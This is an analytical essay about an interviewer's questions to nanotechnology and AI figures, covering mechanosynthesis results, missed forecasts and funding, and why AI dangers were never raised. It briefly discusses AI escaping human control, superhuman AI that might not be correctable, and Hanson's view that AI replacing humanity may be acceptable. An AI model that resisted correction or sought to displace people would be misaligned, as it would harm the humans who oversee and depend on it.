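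These results address Smalley's objections better than Moriarty's. *Mechanosynthesis*, on the cryonics site Biostasis, argues that sticky and fat fingers have turned out to be design problems, at least in these limited systems, and the success rates support that. But the team worked on silicon, the material Moriarty had already found easier, and none of the three papers reports work on a diamond surface. Each molecule also has to be replaced after it reacts, whereas a nanofactory's tools would have to reload. Moriarty's doubts about scale remain too, because the Nanofactory Collaboration's plan calls for assembling finished parts into machines and running millions of assembly lines at once, and these experiments have not started on either.

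| Guest and interview | Forecast | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas, 2005 | Diamond mechanosynthesis by 2010 to 2015 | Missed; carbon placed on silicon in 2026 |
| Freitas, 2005 | Medical nanorobots in the 2020s | None exist |
| Roco, 2006 | Advanced applications between 2016 and 2036 | Still open |
| Von Ehr, about 2009 or later | Rudimentary molecular manufacturing by 2020 | Missed |
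| Merkle, 2010 | Nanofactories by 2030, given focus and money | Very unlikely |
| Moriarty, 2011 | Nanostructures built by computer, without an operator, by 2040 | Still open |

### Was money the problem?

Proponents reply that the dates slipped because nobody funded the work, and they have a good case for the years up to 2010. The Nanofactory Collaboration valued the time and equipment its members contributed at about $0.2 million a year from 2001 to 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010, with much of the increase coming from Moriarty's British government grant. That adds up to less than $4 million in ten years, while the group wanted $1 million to $5 million a year.

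The argument is much weaker for the years since. According to a biography in Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, the chemist Damian Allis joined a private company called Nanofactory Corporation in 2008, alongside two leading proponents of diamondoid nanotechnology, presumably Freitas and Merkle. Canadian Bank Note, which makes banknotes and passports, bought the company in 2017 and turned it into CBN Nano Technologies. The Government of Canada put $40 million into a $220 million project there, according to its *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019). One of the first planned products was a fraud-proof security feature.

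Outsiders could easily have thought the field was dead during those years, because patent applications had replaced journal articles, as Allis explains in Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025). Brian Wang, whose blog published the Merkle and Von Ehr interviews, also had a stake in the outcome as one of Nanofactory's first angel investors, as Wang discloses in *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers*. That is a reason to treat the blog's enthusiasm for the subject with some care.

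The money seems to have helped, since the company has done things that Moriarty's small group could not. But a project with a budget of $220 million, many times what Freitas and Merkle had asked for, took about seven years from the government's announcement to put 18 carbon atoms in a pattern on silicon. More money in 2005 would probably have produced that result some years earlier, but it seems very unlikely that a few million dollars a year would have produced a nanofactory by 2030.

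## Did Olson ask about the dangers of AI, and what did Olson believe?

In nine interviews between 2005 and 2020, Olson never asked whether AI might escape human control or harm people. Seven of them appeared on Next Big Future: three with Goertzel and one each with Markram, Merkle, Robin Hanson and Koene. The other two are earlier interviews with Freitas and Kurzweil. Olson also interviewed other people, and may have raised the question with one of them.

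Olson's guests gave him openings to ask about the dangers of AI. In 2009 Goertzel said that superhuman AI would very likely follow human-level AI within a few years. Anyone worried about control would want to know who would be in charge of such a machine and whether they could still correct it if its goals turned out to be wrong. Olson next asked about the biggest impediment to research. In 2006 Kurzweil told him that machines would examine and improve their own source code, and called intelligence "the most powerful force in the universe". Olson then asked what advice he had for people investing in nanotechnology companies.

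Olson seems to have worked from prepared lists, so he may not have seen one answer before choosing the next question. The order of the questions therefore reveals less than it seems to. The fact that none of the lists included a question about danger matters more, because an editor could have cut one such question but is very unlikely to have cut nine.

### What Olson asked about instead

Olson did ask about other consequences: whether machines could be sentient, what would happen to economic growth, whether people could upload their minds, and whether China would lead in nanotechnology. Kurzweil had already said in 2006 that China was far outpacing the United States in training scientists and engineers. He considered this a real concern for national competitiveness, but he didn't think the contest was zero-sum because Chinese engineers create value for everyone.

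Robin Hanson told Olson that once people could copy minds into computers, the economy could double within months. At 3% growth a year, an economy takes about 23 years to double. One that doubled every three months would be 16 times as large after a year.

The argument depends on how fast the supply of workers can grow. A factory owner today can get more machines within weeks, but new workers take about twenty years to raise and educate, and extra machines are of little use without people to run them. An emulated worker would arrive fully trained, and each further copy would cost only as much as the computer it ran on. The number of workers could then grow as fast as the number of machines, until something else ran short, such as energy, raw materials or chip factories.

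Hanson also thought that copies of a few minds would make up most of our descendants. By the same economics, an employer who can copy the best engineer a million times has little reason to pay for the second best, so a few very productive people would each have an enormous number of copies.

Olson had asked about growth, but many people would call this future dangerous. Anyone living on wages would have to compete with workers who needed only hardware and electricity. The problem doesn't depend on copying brains, since companies already run many copies of one trained AI model at once.

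Hanson is less troubled. In a later interview, Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he argues that people should think of AI as their descendants instead of as humanity's greatest threat. He thinks that AI replacing humans may be part of civilisation's natural evolution, and that the way human culture is evolving may be a bigger danger than technology. He could therefore accept nearly every forecast made by someone who fears AI and disagree only about whether a future without humans would be a loss. Olson might have drawn this out years earlier if he had asked Hanson directly.

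### Weapons, replicators and Kurzweil's reassurance

Freitas, not Olson, raised the dangers of nanotechnology in their interview. When they discussed the Foresight Institute's shift from assemblers to nanofactories, Freitas said he thought the institute mainly wanted to move a bitter debate away from the fear of runaway replicators. Runaway replicators are machines that roam freely and copy themselves out of control, so a factory fixed to a desk sounds less alarming.

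But the shift did not remove the danger. According to Freitas, either machine could make medical nanorobots or "life-denying nanoweapons", including ecophages, hypothetical replicators that would consume living things to copy themselves. He called ecophages "everyone's favorite bugaboo", so he evidently thought people worried about them too much. He concluded that researchers should develop the underlying technologies as soon as possible.

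Olson asked Freitas whether desktop manufacturing could arrive by 2020, but not who should be allowed to own the machines. That question matters a great deal if one machine can make both medicines and weapons. Olson next asked whether Freitas had written his book on self-replicating machines to convince sceptics that molecular manufacturing was feasible. Freitas mentioned that the book discusses safety at length, and Olson moved on to another of Freitas's books.

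In the second Nanotech.biz interview, Olson asked whether there were diseases medical nanorobots couldn't cure, whether the immune system would attack them, and whether they could wipe out bacteria, which adapt so well. Freitas conceded that they couldn't wipe out bacteria, because Earth may have about 10^31 of them and many would survive somewhere whatever people did. He thought the immune system could not destroy diamondoid robots, but the body might react in ways that stopped them working. Inflamed tissue might also form around any that stayed for a long time, which would be a risk to the patient, although Olson had asked about the robots' survival. Freitas also said regulators would need to test nanorobots for safety before doctors used them.

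Olson had another chance to ask about dangers when he asked Freitas about Kurzweil's brain nanorobots. Freitas's fibre network would link an outside computer to robots that could suppress or replace the signals passing between nerve cells. Whoever controlled that computer could presumably decide what the person saw and heard, but neither Olson nor Freitas mentioned this.

Kurzweil came closest to discussing an AI takeover when Olson asked him about the word "singularity". He expected the machine intelligence created in a single year of the 2040s to be a billion times more powerful than all human brains combined. But he said this "isn't an alien invasion", because people would have the technology inside their own bodies and brains.

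That reassurance covers only machines that are part of a person. In the same interview, Kurzweil told Olson that human-level AI would also appear in robots and virtual bodies, and that narrow AI was already guiding weapons. Olson didn't ask about any of this or about the misuse of nanotechnology, which is surprising because the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology was the first to publish the interview.

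### What a safety organisation asked Koene

In 2014 Luke Muehlhauser interviewed Koene for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he then ran that works on preventing a catastrophe from superhuman AI. Muehlhauser was clearly concerned about AI, yet none of his eight questions was about danger either. He asked how emulation might work, what research should come next and when results might arrive.

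Sentience and uploading were among Olson's interests, but Muehlhauser set aside consciousness and personal identity at the start and asked only about an emulation good enough to fill a human social role, such as a job. That is enough for Robin Hanson's argument, because an employer mainly cares whether the copy can do the work.

He also examined the technical case more closely than Olson usually did. He went through the assumptions in a report from a 2007 brain emulation workshop with Koene, who had attended the workshop. Koene objected that the report was not really a roadmap, because it dealt almost entirely with recording the brain's structure and gave no workable plan for finding out what each part does.

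Koene planned to treat a small piece of brain as a black box. Researchers would record the signals going in and coming out, then find a mathematical function that turns the inputs into the outputs. Ted Berger's experimental prosthesis for the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, already worked this way. For a whole brain, researchers would have to do the same for a vast number of pieces and map how they connect.

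Muehlhauser then raised an objection from the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis, who held that no computer could emulate a brain because consciousness comes from unpredictable interactions among billions of cells. Koene replied that a copy doesn't need infinite precision, just as a digital recording loses some of the original sound but keeps what listeners care about. He added that the brain itself does a lot to make its signals reliable, such as using redundant groups of neurons, and that Nicolelis had offered no evidence that biological cells could do something an emulation could not.

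When Muehlhauser asked about the fruit fly, Koene guessed that a first draft of an emulated fly brain was at least 15 to 17 years away, or 2029 to 2031. He wondered whether anything but scale would then separate a fly from a human, and how success with flies would affect funding for "a race to scale the procedure to humans". Such a race would seem an obvious concern for MIRI, since people in a hurry tend to skip precautions, but Muehlhauser next asked about Koene's own research plans.

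The head of MIRI let that pass, so Olson's failure to pursue Goertzel's remark about superhuman AI is weak evidence of what Olson believed. Interviewers tend to ask experts about their expertise, and Koene's was neural tissue. Someone worried about a technology also has good reason to ask whether and when it will work, because the answers determine how long there is to prepare.

The comparison is not quite fair, because MIRI published a great deal about danger elsewhere, while Olson has no such record and left the subject out of nine interviews. If an interviewer who considered AI risk a leading issue had a 30% chance of raising it in any one interview, the chance of never raising it in nine would be 0.7^9, or about 4%. For an interviewer who thought the danger was real but had only a 10% chance of raising it each time, the chance would be 0.9^9, or about 39%. These percentages are only illustrations,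 and the interviews are not independent, since a person who reuses the same kinds of questions will keep leaving out the same subjects. But they suggest that danger was probably not one of Olson's main interests, and that there is very little reason to think Olson dismissed it.

Ignorance of the dangers is not a good explanation for Olson's choice of questions. Freitas told Olson about the fear of runaway replicators in 2005, and the press often covered the dangers of AI by the time of the last Goertzel interview in 2020.

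### Olson's own views

Very few of Olson's known signed statements express an opinion. The 2001 message to the Foresight Institute shows sympathy for Drexler's side of the nanotechnology dispute. Olson also sent the Freitas interview to Fight Aging!, presumably expecting supporters of life extension to like it, but this is weak evidence of Olson's own views because most interviewers want readers. Neither the message nor the submission is about AI.

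The assumptions in Olson's questions are more useful, and many of them suggest enthusiasm. Olson asked Freitas when other universities would offer degrees in molecular nanotechnology, and whether advanced medical nanotechnology would appear within a decade of the first desktop assembler. Someone who doubted that a desktop assembler would ever exist would probably have asked about that first. Olson also treated a lack of money as holding research back, the explanation several guests preferred.

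Some of Olson's questions also suggest caution. In one Next Big Future interview, Olson assumed that the diamond route to molecular manufacturing would take at least 20 years. Olson's interviews on the site date from about 2009 onwards, so this meant roughly 2029 at the earliest, whereas Freitas thought medical nanorobots might arrive during the 2020s. When asking Freitas about desktop manufacturing by 2020, Olson attributed the forecast to "those who claim" it. This wording isn't firm evidence of Olson's own views, because interviewers often adopt a guest's or critic's assumptions to get an answer.

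Olson's beliefs are even harder to infer when he played devil's advocate, by asking why researchers didn't simulate a fruit fly first or how a guest would answer people sceptical about AI. He could have asked either question because he shared the objection or because he hoped to hear it refuted. The fruit fly question was a good one whatever the motive. Koene told Muehlhauser that the fly was a much better small model of a mammal's brain than the worm *C. elegans*. The worm's neurons do not communicate in spikes, and each of the 302 is so specialised that it is more like a whole region of a human brain.

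In 2020, Olson asked Goertzel about OpenCog's missed roadmap, which is the best evidence that Olson was more than a fan. A disappointed supporter might have asked the same question, and Olson had returned to Goertzel more than once. But Olson had already expressed doubts in 2006, telling Kurzweil that most technological predictions had been inaccurate.

Olson most likely wanted these technologies, thought they were possible and did not trust the schedules. The evidence for this is reasonably good for nanotechnology, because the 2001 message supports it. For AI, the only evidence is Olson's questions, which don't show whether Olson expected it to be safe.
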